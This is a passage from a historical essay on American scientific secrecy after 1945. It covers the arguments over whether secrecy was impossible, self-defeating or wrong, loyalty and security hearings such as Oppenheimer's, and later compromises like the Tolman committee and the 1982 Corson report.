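The eighteen months were Szilard's best guess, and he had quarrelled with the Army throughout the project. His British example is also limited, because Frisch, Peierls and Simon were working in secret too and did not publish their conclusions. They succeeded because they could talk to each other. A government could therefore accept everything Szilard said and still keep its secrets from outsiders, as long as it let insiders talk. Los Alamos partly did this by holding regular meetings where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. Szilard's position was consistent, since in 1939 he had wanted to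 keep results from Germany but not from his colleagues.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, took a similar view. In another of TIME's *International* reports from the autumn of 1945, he accepted that some enforced secrecy was necessary and gave the May-Johnson bill half-hearted support. But he called the gossip of scientists "the lifeblood of physics" and did not want the bill's system of total control to become the pattern for the future.

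Letting insiders talk to each other does not help outsiders who could have used the project's results for other purposes. Medical researchers on the bomb project had learned a great deal about how radiation affects health and heredity. The University of Rochester needed approval from Groves's office before it released a report on this work in December 1945. A newspaper editorial complained that the scientists could say they knew the lethal dose of radiation for humans but could not disclose the figure. It warned that the same policy would hold back new treatments for cancer.

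The president of that university, Alan Valentine, made the point with an older example while speaking against plans to restrict research in Germany and Japan. He said the German dye industry had introduced both mustard gas and sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work well against bacterial infections. In 1947 James Newman applied the same reasoning to the new Atomic Energy Act in the *Yale Law Journal*. He argued that the Act's broad controls on information, backed by severe criminal penalties, would impede the scientific progress that Congress also wanted the Act to encourage.

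Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because fewer people can notice them. Quist gives the example of the British navy, which chose a system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. It kept both the candidates and the selection process secret, and it picked an inferior system. Quist considers secrecy a major factor in the decision, which later severely harmed the navy in battle.

### Teaching and recruitment

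Edward Condon left Los Alamos after only a few weeks in 1943, partly because he found the security rules depressing. In a 1946 speech, he warned that if the restrictions continued, university students would soon learn only a watered-down, Army-approved version of the laws of nature. He later wrote about the subject for general readers in *Science, secrecy, security*, published in *Harper's* magazine (Condon, 1950).

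Condon's worry about students concerns a harm that grows over time. A physicist who loses access to a secret result this year can still work on other problems. But if professors cannot teach a subject, in ten years the country will have fewer people who understand it, including for its own secret projects.

The most detailed account of these harms from the period is *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (Cornell University Press, 1950; now open access), by the lawyer Walter Gellhorn. He drew on two years of research and many interviews with scientists, administrators and defence officials. In the chapter "The Balance Sheet of Secrecy", he argued that jobs that forbid publication are unattractive to the ablest scientists, who make their names by publishing. Some also stayed away because they feared that a security inquiry would damage their reputations. He added that secrecy had hindered universities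 from setting up schools that could have trained nuclear scientists in large numbers.

*Too Much Security?* (Ratner, 1950), a review of the book for Harvard's student newspaper, highlights two further problems with secrecy. Government laboratories repeated each other's work because they had trouble communicating. The government also sometimes classified a discovery while a private group published the same finding openly, so the restriction hindered government scientists without keeping anything from rivals.

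Interviews are good evidence that scientists disliked the rules and that particular projects suffered, but weaker evidence of how much research the country lost overall, since people who resent a system are likely to blame it for their problems. Gellhorn had no statistics that could separate the effect of secrecy from other changes in American science, and researchers did not try to measure that effect until much later.

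Businessmen made similar complaints to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had asked a committee under James Parker, president of the Detroit Edison Company, how industry could help its programme. According to TIME, the committee replied that industry could do little until the Commission told it much more. It said that the secrecy was in many cases unnecessary and even harmful to the programme, and that companies often did not know where to go for the most basic information. One Commission employee retorted that industry was "drooling" to get atomic processes. He was partly right about the committee's motives, but a company that can profit from a technology may also be the one most likely to improve it.

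### Openness between governments

Bohr thought secrecy was dangerous in itself because governments tend to assume the worst about what they cannot see. During the war he had tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of agreeing on controls before an arms race began. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, helped him get a meeting with Churchill in May 1944, but it went badly. In September Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated.

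Bohr made his case in an open letter to the United Nations, dated 9 June 1950. He called for an "open world" in which people and information could move freely between countries and governments could learn about each other's technical projects, including military preparations. He believed countries would cooperate more easily if they could see that their neighbours were not preparing to attack. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and the letter had little effect on policy.

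Szilard had suggested a more modest version in his 1945 testimony. American physicists would spend four-week "vacations" in Russia and Russian physicists would do the same in America, so that each group could check that the other country was not making military use of atomic energy. The Denver conference also recommended exchanging large numbers of scientists with other countries. A scientist who visits a laboratory can see what equipment it has and what its staff are working on, and has a good chance of noticing if scientists across a whole field have suddenly stopped discussing their work.

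People who wanted international control also needed technical information to design it. In the first months after the war, social scientists studying inspection had no engineering data for judging whether it would work. Many physicists could not help them, because compartmentalisation had let each learn about only one part of the project.

In March 1946 the State Department published a plan, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, to place dangerous materials and plants under international authority. Wellerstein stresses that the plan relied explicitly on physical control of materials, not on secrecy. This gave the scientists an answer to officials who asked what would protect the country without secrecy. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and inspectors can measure quantities of uranium more easily than they can track the spread of ideas.

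Ridenour supported international control for a related reason, the futility of trying to defend against atomic attack. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that his paper on this futility accompanied a statement by scientists urging the government to start work on world cooperation at once. An international agreement is the main protection left if secrets do not last and defences do not work.

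He kept pressing after the Act passed. Hewlett and Duncan write that in 1947 he badgered the Atomic Energy Commission to supply scientists abroad with radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements used in medical and biological research. The next spring he wrote an angry letter to its chairman, David Lilienthal, blaming the Commission's failings on its reluctance to upset "ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

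Bohr's proposal depended on the cooperation of the Soviet government, which under Stalin severely limited travel and information. If only one side opens its laboratories, the other learns a great deal and gives nothing in return. Bohr knew the Soviet Union would find openness difficult, but thought a serious offer would at least put pressure on any government that refused it. This is plausible, though a government that controls what its citizens hear may be able to ignore such pressure for a long time.

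### Impossible, self-defeating or wrong

Opponents of secrecy often failed to distinguish three claims: that secrecy is impossible, that it is self-defeating, and that it is wrong in principle. These claims require different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy is impossible | Rivals have the scientists, equipment and money to find the same facts soon enough to matter | Ridenour, the Denver conference |
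| Secrecy is self-defeating | Secrecy slows the country's own work more than the rival's, or makes the rival more dangerous | Szilard, Newman, Condon, Gellhorn, Bohr, Teller |
| Secrecy is wrong in principle | Free communication is part of what science or a free society is, and deserves protection even when secrecy works | Dale and, in part, Polanyi |

Dale came closest to objecting to secrecy on principle. In a 1946 lecture on the freedom of science, he argued that scientists had accepted secrecy to win the war and should not let it become normal in peacetime. He thought science would cease to be a common search for truth if findings were kept secret for national advantage. Polanyi also valued the free pursuit of truth for its own sake, although his jigsaw puzzle analogy is an argument about efficiency.

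A claim of principle does not depend on how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb, so it would hold even if secrecy worked very well. For the same reason, it is unlikely to persuade an official worried about an attack. Dale did not treat the principle as absolute, since he had accepted secrecy during the war. Anyone who makes an exception for wartime has to explain why an equally serious danger in peacetime would not justify one.

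The claim that secrecy is impossible is also in tension with the claim that it is self-defeating. If scientists depend heavily on each other's results, withholding American results should slow Soviet scientists too, and if Soviet scientists can do without them, it is less obvious why Americans cannot. An opponent of secrecy can answer that restrictions hurt both countries but hurt the home country more, because its own researchers usually make the most use of its results, since they work on similar problems with similar equipment and can question the scientists who produced them. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each field.

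### The value of a delay

The most serious objection is that the scientists proved only that secrets don't last, and a temporary lead may still be worth having. Ridenour showed that someone else would have invented the magnetron, but a commander with better radar for three years may win the war in that time.

The scientists replied that secrecy also delays the country that imposes it. A restriction increases that country's lead only if it slows the rival more than it slows the country's own researchers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States is on course to finish a new kind of reactor in 48 months and a rival in 72, a lead of 24 months. If secrecy delays the rival by 6 months and the Americans by 9, the lead falls to 21 months. If it delays the Americans by only 2 months, the lead grows to 28.

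This reply is good because it answers the defenders of secrecy on their own terms. It can also explain why both sides were so confident. Officials could picture a foreign laboratory using a leaked document, but nobody could identify a discovery that Americans had missed because two people never met. Szilard's estimate of eighteen months was a rare attempt to quantify such a loss.

Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, was still making the same argument in the early 1960s. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Can't Accommodate Cold War Demands* summarised his view that classifying a discovery produces a time lag usually too small to matter and makes it difficult for scientists to exchange ideas. Piel did not want to abolish secrecy, but he thought the military used it clumsily and too often.

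Edward Teller, who wanted the United States to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in weapons, argued that secrecy was making this harder. In 1970 he served on a Defense Department panel, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, that suggested the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if it acted alone. The panel considered this impractical and recommended a large cut in classification instead.

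Teller liked to compare nuclear weapons with computers. The United States had kept its nuclear work very secret, and the Soviet Union had caught up anyway. American computer companies had worked much more openly and were far ahead. But the two fields differed in more than secrecy. Computer companies had a huge commercial market at home, which the Soviet economy could not match, while the Soviet government gave nuclear weapons the highest priority. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, so the American lead did not arise under complete openness.

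The reply about lost progress works best for results with many uses, such as a measurement that reactor engineers, doctors and biologists all need. It is much weaker for the dimensions of a bomb component, which few people outside a weapons laboratory could use for anything good. Gellhorn accepted that officials should not hesitate to keep a matter secret if its only significance was military, but he thought some military significance was not enough to justify secrecy when the same knowledge had other uses.

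## The civil liberties case against scientific secrecy

James Newman, the lawyer who had advised Senator McMahon's committee, worried that the Atomic Energy Act could harm scientists as well as science. In his 1947 *Yale Law Journal* article, he considered how the act's criminal clauses applied to a researcher who had never worked for the government. Like Dale's objection on principle, Newman's would hold even if secrecy delayed a rival, because it concerns the government's right to restrict private citizens and the risk that officials will misuse that power.

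### Ten years in prison, or death

Newman read Section 10 of the Act, which contained the secrecy rules, as covering a scientist in a private laboratory with no government funds. If that scientist published Restricted Data with "reason to believe" it would help another nation, a court could impose ten years in prison. The maximum penalty was higher if the prosecutor could prove a more culpable state of mind.

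| What the prosecutor had to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Intent to injure the United States, if the jury also recommended the higher penalty | Life imprisonment or death |

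The ten-year penalty was the main threat to a scientist who only wanted to publish. The clause covered an advantage to "any foreign nation", so a prosecutor did not have to show that the country was hostile.

The Espionage Act uses similar words, and in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court held that they require bad faith. Judges might well have protected such a scientist in the same way, but nobody could be sure in advance. With ten years in prison at stake, a careful person would probably not publish the paper. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up speech that the law may allow because the penalty for a mistake is so severe.

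The Atomic Energy Act's requirement that a jury recommend any death sentence became important in the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. In 1951 a judge sentenced them to death under the Espionage Act, without a jury recommendation, for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. In June 1953 Justice William Douglas halted the executions so that the courts could consider whether the Atomic Energy Act should have governed the sentence. The full Supreme Court overruled him two days later, partly because the atomic spying had taken place before the Act was passed, and the Rosenbergs were executed that evening.

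No American court has convicted a scientist under these clauses for publishing privately produced work. Defenders of the Act can reasonably cite this as a sign of restraint, but officials could also stop a publication without going to court.

### The University of Pennsylvania book

Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out how the atomic bomb functioned. The group, five faculty members and four graduate students, was led by the physicist William Stephens. All had done war work on radar and none on the bomb, so they had never promised to keep atomic secrets. In the autumn of 1945 they gave each other seminars based on the Smyth Report and published papers, and early in 1946 they turned their notes into a book. Their department head wrote in the introduction that any physicist, of any nationality,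 could have learned as much from the same sources.

Their publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two reviewers, who thought the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship. They then agreed to let the War Department read the book, and asked it to confirm that summaries of published work, with scientific comments, were unrestricted.

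The Manhattan Project's Declassification Office had never reviewed work from outside the project. It sent the most sensitive chapters to Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, and his colleague John Manley. One chapter plainly broke their rules, but they could not see how to tell the authors without making things worse. If they marked particular sentences, they would show the nine authors, who had no clearances, which guesses were right. They could ask the authors to leave out a whole topic, which would reveal less but also remove harmless material. Bradbury urged the War Department to say only that the book involved no project work.

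Even a yes or no from officials can give away a secret. An author might submit one version of an idea and get approval, then submit another and meet an objection, and so learn which was closer to the truth. If officials never comment, nobody can test guesses this way, but some correct guesses will be published.

Groves would not accept that. In July 1946 William Hutchinson, who ran the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia twice and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports. He asked where they had found a production figure and a technical term that was taboo inside the project. Stephens replied that the figure came from Niels Bohr, quoted in the *New York Times*, and that the term was in the dictionary. Hutchinson was satisfied when the physicists offered to rewrite the section on bomb design, but Groves insisted that they remove it. If they refused, the War Department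 would tell their publisher that it objected to the book. They agreed to remove it on condition that Groves state in writing that nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. He declined, saying he did not know enough about the matter.

The Atomic Energy Act was not yet in force when the authors cut the section, so the cut was formally voluntary. After the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the case in January 1947, it also came to involve people who had merely received a copy of the manuscript. The authors had sent out 30 or 40 copies, and if the deleted section was Restricted Data, officials had to recover every one. The publisher had lost the list of recipients, so an FBI agent asked Stephens to write it out from memory. Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to these people, some of whom might never have read the manuscript. He also asked the Commission what it objected to and on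 what grounds. In February 1948 it replied that it could not approve the book in its present form. The book came out late that year without the section and received little notice.

The authors had no fair way to dispute the decision, because they were not allowed to hear the reasons for it and no judge ever considered whether the objection was sound. The officials did have grounds for concern, though, since the deleted section contained an important idea that was still secret.

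The way the system chose whom to restrain is harder to defend. Wellerstein suggests that the government would probably have done nothing if the authors had published without asking first. Asking got them into trouble, so a less scrupulous author could have printed the same idea without interference.

### How clearances reached opinions and friendships

Robert Vought had worked on the book as a graduate student. Late in 1948 the Commission held a hearing on his security clearance, and his part in the book counted against him. Stephens had to testify that the affair had been a fuss about nothing.

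Officials who grant clearances have to judge character as well as conduct, and after the war they also judged political opinions. Jahoda and Cook (1952) explain in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* that the government ran two overlapping programmes, one for security and one for loyalty. An official could call someone a security risk merely for talking too much when drunk. Doubting someone's loyalty was a more serious charge because it implied that he might betray the country on purpose. The loyalty rules applied to every federal employee, including those who had no access to secrets.

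President Truman's loyalty order of March 1947 let agencies dismiss an employee if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe he was disloyal. In 1951 Truman changed the test to "reasonable doubt" about the employee's loyalty, so an agency could now dismiss someone it believed to be loyal if it was not quite sure. Agencies could also consider "sympathetic association" with any group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations. In security cases they could suspend employees without telling them the specific charges, and those employees had no appeal outside the agency.

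The social psychologists Jahoda and Cook interviewed 70 federal employees and 15 university teachers about the government's loyalty and security programmes. Some interviewees compared the programmes to Gestapo methods. Most did not distinguish the official programmes from congressional hearings or private blacklists. One interviewee described a man in a small town whose employer had asked him to resign because his wife had attended a peace meeting. The interviews show what some professional people feared, but not how many shared those fears, because Jahoda and Cook did not try to find a representative sample.

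Much of the evidence came from FBI informants whom the accused could not identify or question. Courts usually allowed this on the theory that a government job is a privilege, so losing it is not a punishment. In *Bailey v. Richardson* (1951), an evenly split Supreme Court let stand the dismissal of a woman who never learned who had accused her. According to *Due Process in Security Dismissals*, an article from the period, the boards always insisted that they were conducting inquiries, not prosecutions. Many criminal trial protections therefore did not apply, although a person labeled disloyal might never work in the field again.

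In March 1948, the House Un-American Activities Committee publicly called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon had advised McMahon's committee and was by then director of the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, finds that the House committee never accused him of a specific improper act. It complained that his clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission was still pending, though the delay was due to a routine backlog. It also cited his contacts with foreigners, his acquaintance with an alleged spy and his membership of a society that exchanged published scientific work with the Soviet Union. As evidence that his views were dangerous, it quoted a 1946 speech in which he had called for scientific cooperation between the two countries.

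The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared Condon a week before the attack, and the main scientific societies defended him. Wang reports Condon's complaint that he could deny having a wart on his nose, but if called one of the ugliest men in town, he could only argue that he was quite pretty. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer. In 1954, when he was working in industry, the Navy suspended a new clearance that a review board had just granted him, and he gave up trying to get it back.

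### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer was one of the best-known scientists in the United States and still advised the government on atomic weapons. William Borden, a former congressional aide, had told the FBI in November 1953 that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer insisted on a hearing before a three-man board of the Atomic Energy Commission. Richard Polenberg, who edited the transcript as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes him as determined to clear his name.

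The board voted two to one against him. TIME's *The Atom* reported that the two members in the majority cleared him of any present disloyalty and even praised his discretion. They still recommended against restoring his clearance, because they held that "any doubts whatsoever must be resolved in favor of the national security". That rule is very difficult to satisfy, because almost anyone's life contains something that could raise a doubt, and even a small doubt can outweigh any amount of evidence of good service.

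Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, defended this approach with a comparison when he questioned the banker John McCloy. According to TIME's *National Affairs*, Robb asked whether McCloy's bank employed anyone who had long been friendly with thieves and safecrackers. McCloy said he knew of no one. Robb had a fair point, since a bank can move a doubtful employee away from the vault before a robbery happens. But he was assuming that Oppenheimer's left-wing friends were like criminals, which was part of what the board had to decide.

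Oppenheimer had also given the board a reason to doubt him that was unrelated to his opinions. He admitted that in 1943 he had told security officers a false story about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. An agency can reasonably hold such a lie against someone who handles secrets. But the majority also counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. In 1949, when the government asked for his advice, he had opposed a crash programme to build the bomb. If an adviser can lose his clearance partly for giving unwelcome advice, other advisers have a reason to tell officials what they want to hear.

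*The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay in *Partisan Review*, criticised the procedure at Oppenheimer's security hearing. It argued that Roger Robb, the Atomic Energy Commission's counsel, tried only to discredit Oppenheimer and called only witnesses who would help him do so. In a trial, the prosecution would have had to state its case first and prove it, but at the hearing the defence went first and carried the burden of proof. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when the board discussed secret material.

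The full Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one in June 1954. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, dissented. By then the Commission had published the 993-page transcript (Linder, 2020, *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*), although the board had told witnesses that their testimony would be confidential. It included lawyers' questions to Oppenheimer's wife about her first husband, who had died in the Spanish Civil War. Tribune's *The Inquisition of Oppenheimer* (2024) quotes an intelligence officer's unfavourable assessment that "the only undivided loyalty that he can give is to science". In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

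### Fairer procedures

The same methods spread to people whose work involved no secrets. In The Scientist's *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, a biomedical scientist recalled that he and his colleagues learned at a large meeting in April 1954 that the Public Health Service had refused or revoked grants for unclassified research because of reports from unnamed informers. The researchers could not find out what the charges were, so they could not answer them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955), anger about security procedures overshadowed the scientific sessions when the American Association for the Advancement of Science met in Berkeley at the end of 1954.

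As Ratner summarised it, Walter Gellhorn's 1950 proposal was for the government to limit its security programme to scientific work very closely connected with national defence, and for anyone who wanted stricter rules to show that they were needed. Gellhorn thought cases such as Klaus Fuchs's called for intensive counter-espionage, but he said the mass investigations of employees' politics had caught no spies. He devoted a chapter to fair procedure for people who still needed a clearance. He wanted the accused to receive specific charges and a better chance to answer the witnesses against them.

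His proposal is hard to dismiss as naive because it keeps clearances and does not require the government to reveal any technical secrets. Its drawback is that an informant inside a spy ring may stop helping if the suspect can learn his name, so counter-intelligence officers would sometimes have to choose between keeping a source and pursuing a case. That is a reason to protect some sources, but it does not explain why officers also had to protect a neighbour who had passed on gossip.

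In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court considered the case of an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance, and with it his job at a private company, because of statements from people he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to use such a procedure, but it did not decide whether the Constitution forbade it. In 1960 President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' employees a limited right to cross-examine witnesses. The dispute returned in 1970, when thirty scientists organised a petition against a new bill on clearances. According to Science for the People's *Proposed Legislation Threatens to Silence Scientists*, they objected that the bill did not guarantee full disclosure of the charges or any cross-examination of hostile witnesses.

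### Nunn May, Kliueva and Roskin

The British physicist Alan Nunn May worked on atomic energy in Montreal during the war. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer small samples of uranium and reports on the research. The documents that Igor Gouzenko took when he defected led investigators to Nunn May, and British police arrested him in March 1946. He pleaded guilty under the Official Secrets Act, and on 1 May a judge sentenced him to ten years, of which he served more than six.

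Nunn May said that he had acted for the safety of mankind, and some British scientists campaigned for a shorter sentence. His supporters pointed out that the Soviet Union had been an ally at the time. That argument is relevant to the length of his sentence, but it gives little support to the case against secrecy law. He had accepted a duty of secrecy when he joined the project, and he gave his information privately to one government, so the public learned nothing.

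The Canadian government's treatment of other suspects in the same affair is more troubling. Under a secret order, it detained them in February 1946 and questioned them for weeks without access to lawyers. Courts later acquitted several of them.

Soviet scientists faced a much harsher system. Nina Kliueva and Grigorii Roskin, a married couple in Moscow, were trying to treat cancer with a preparation made from a parasite. In 1946 the American ambassador visited their laboratory. Later that year Vasilii Parin, a senior medical official, took their manuscript and samples to the United States with his minister's approval. Early in 1947 Stalin decided that they had given away a valuable Soviet discovery. Parin received a 25-year sentence for espionage and stayed in prison until after Stalin's death. In June Kliueva and Roskin appeared before a "court of honour", a public trial staged by their ministry,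 which reprimanded them for unpatriotic conduct.

Within days the Soviet government issued a decree that punished the disclosure of state secrets with long terms in labour camps. The accompanying list of secrets covered discoveries and unfinished research in every field of science until an official permitted publication. The American Act also kept information secret until an official released it, but only information about atomic energy. The Soviet government applied the same rule to a cancer treatment that never became an established therapy.

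The Soviet case illustrates the danger of a rule that makes everything secret by default, even if, as an American defender of secrecy could fairly answer, Stalin's government would have persecuted scientists under any law or none. When officials don't have to identify secrets in advance, they can decide after the event that someone has betrayed one. Nunn May was tried in open court under a statute that had existed for decades, while Parin went to prison for something his superiors had allowed him to do.

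### What the public could not know

Secrecy affected the rights of citizens as well as scientists. Citizens and their representatives cannot judge their government if they cannot learn what it is doing. Senator McMahon, for whom the Atomic Energy Act was named, made this complaint. Early in 1949 he asked publicly whether the country had five atomic bombs, fifty or five hundred. He compared Congress to a general who has to train his troops without knowing how much ammunition they will get.

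Very few people knew the size of the atomic stockpile. When the Atomic Energy Commission briefed Truman on it in April 1947, it left the figures blank in the written report and told him them in person. The Atomic Energy Act required the Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", but members of the committee had preferred not to ask for the number.

Officials had a strong reason for this secrecy. In the first years after the war the stockpile was very small, and publishing its size might have emboldened the Soviet government. But Congress needed the same information, from which it could have learned that its military plans relied on weapons the country did not yet have.

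That defence does not cover everything the Commission hid. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. Most of the patients did not know what they had received. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, a Commission official, wrote in a memorandum that the Commission should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he directed that such documents be classified as secret.

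Haywood used a marking meant for military secrets to protect the Commission from the public and the courts, and he did not mention the Soviet Union or any other rival. Patients and their families could not sue over an injection if they did not know about it.

President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate these and other experiments. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer that were unlikely to have harmed anyone, and many researchers had published their results. But the committee found that officials had kept some information secret because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. It recommended an apology and compensation for people whom this secrecy had prevented from pursuing a grievance. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8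 million to the families of twelve people who had received injections.

The memorandum is probably the best evidence for the civil liberties case, because the official recorded an improper motive in it. It does not show how often other officials had the same motive. Most officials who misuse secrecy have no reason to write down their motives, and many may mistake harm to their agency for harm to the country.

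### The government's replies

Defenders of the security system shared some of these concerns. Donovan and Jones (1949) wrote in *Program for a Democratic Counter Attack to Communist Penetration of Government Service* that the country had to find ways to defend free institutions "and yet retain their freedom". William Donovan had run American intelligence operations during the war. People who hold this view see secrecy as one of the ways a free country survives.

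Defenders of secrecy argue that scientists consent to it when they take the job. Nobody has to work on weapons, and scientists who choose to do so know that they will need a clearance and will not be free to publish as they like. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court agreed that no one has a right to a clearance and that an agency may refuse one when it has doubts. Judges have also enforced secrecy agreements against former intelligence officers who wanted to publish.

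The argument that scientists consented to secrecy is a good answer to Nunn May's case but only a partial answer to Oppenheimer's, because consent to keep secrets does not obviously include consent to anonymous accusations or to questions about a wife's first marriage. The argument does not apply to people who never agreed to keep secrets. The Pennsylvania physicists had taken no atomic job, the researchers who lost their health grants worked on nothing secret, and the patients did not know that there was a secret. Newman's private scientist is in the same position.

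Consent also means less when there are few alternatives. A physicist who refused a clearance in 1950 could still study cosmic rays or teach, but a reactor specialist who refused one could hardly practise his profession, because the Commission controlled both the fuel and the data.

The government's other answer is that abuse calls for better oversight rather than publication. If an official hides an unethical experiment, Congress can investigate without publishing bomb designs. Committees can hear secret evidence in private, as Inman later suggested, and an agency's own inspectors can read its files. Since 1972, presidential orders on classification have also barred officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

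This answer works well for the dimensions of a weapon, which most voters do not need to know. It works less well when the secret is a policy, or when overseers do not want to know, as happened with the joint committee and the stockpile. Overseers also have to learn that there is something to look for. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, spent six years tracing the patients injected with plutonium. Her articles named several of them in November 1993, two months before the President appointed his committee.

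## Middle positions: narrow secrecy and voluntary restraint

Few people in this dispute wanted to keep everything secret or to publish everything. Walter Gellhorn accepted secrecy for matters of purely military interest, and even General Groves wanted to release some of the Manhattan Project's findings. In November 1945 Groves asked seven scientists how much to release. Their answer led to a compromise in which the law still protects secrets, but as few as possible. In the other main compromise, scientists decide for themselves what to hold back.

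### The Tolman committee

Richard Tolman, who had helped choose what went into the Smyth Report, chaired the committee. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Harold Urey, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. The committee finished its first report in about two weeks. Most of this history stayed secret until Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, quoted long passages from the report. Manley was a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run the system the committee designed.

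Tolman's committee gave three reasons for releasing a piece of information. People outside the project might already know most of it, they might easily work it out through theory or minor experiments, or its release might strengthen American science and technology. The reason against was that release would weaken the country's military or international position. Under the tests for the Smyth Report, an item had to be both useful and harmless. The committee instead wanted reviewers to weigh usefulness against harm, so they could accept a small risk for a large benefit. Congress did not write a similar balance into law until 1954.

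The committee then sorted the project's information into three classes.

| Class | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release immediately | The chemistry of fluorine, which was important to industry |
| II | Release at a date that depends on international events | The nuclear properties of certain critical isotopes |
| III | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war really declines | The design of weapons |

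Class II was the most difficult, because its information would help American science and long-term security but also bore directly on making or using bombs. The committee put the size of the stockpile in Class III because it wanted to leave that disclosure to the President and Congress. Five years later, Manley still found it unclear how to obtain a decision on Class III information.

The committee did not believe that concealing science could protect the United States in the long term. It thought that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would "weaken us disastrously for the future—perhaps twenty years hence". The members knew from the war how badly gaps in basic knowledge could hurt a weapons project, but they gave no figures for the harm.

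The committee's advice also depended on a forecast of war, which officials can easily renew. An official who each year expects war within the next ten will keep the information secret indefinitely, and the country will suffer the long-term harm that the committee feared.

### How declassification worked

The committee proposed a review procedure as well as a set of classes. A secret guide would list the topics that reviewers could release. A laboratory's director would vouch that a paper complied with the guide, and one or more scientists from the major laboratories would check it in detail. A central office would make the final decision and prevent delays. Groves approved the plan in March 1946, and the first guide went out at the end of that month, before Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act. The Atomic Energy Commission later kept the system largely unchanged.

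In January 1946 the committee had also recommended releasing a few carefully chosen fields as a whole, so that nobody would need to review each paper. But according to Manley, a "panicky attitude" after the war led many people to think that anything remotely connected with the atom should be secret. The Commission did not officially recognise unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Laboratory officials could then release papers in those areas themselves. In 1949 the programme declassified 1,250 papers, 60 per cent of which did not go through the central office.

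Class I included medical research unless there were other reasons to keep it secret. That exception left room for Colonel Haywood's 1947 order.

The system worked best for technical papers. A general article about the hydrogen bomb by a project employee could pass through a dozen offices, several committees and the State Department, and might reach the President. Manley joked that such an article would be released "if it has not expired along the route".

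### The Corson report

By 1982 the main worry was that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with American technology. Admiral Inman's speech that January started a wide debate, and in August the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego a few days before it opened. The following month a 19-member panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, published the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

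This panel had seen the secret evidence, so critics could not dismiss it as uninformed. All its members received security clearances, six heard intelligence briefings at the highest level, and one was a former director of the National Security Agency.

The panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of Western technology and that a significant part of this damaged American security. But it saw no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a serious loss. Espionage, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment had done more harm. This finding has limits, because help from published research may take years to appear in a weapon and would be hard to trace. The panel had no doubt that open publication had added to Soviet basic science.

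It concluded that the government should leave university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these tests:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
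- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The panel thought that research on aerodynamics and on monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody, should be free of controls. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but changed too slowly to give the Soviet Union much in the near term. Antibody research was moving fast, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. The panel's main example of a sensitive field was part of microelectronics.

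The panel wanted the government to consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. For a few "gray areas" that met all the tests but did not justify classification, it suggested written agreements. These could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project, or require researchers to send a manuscript to the funding agency when they sent it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep count of these restrictions.

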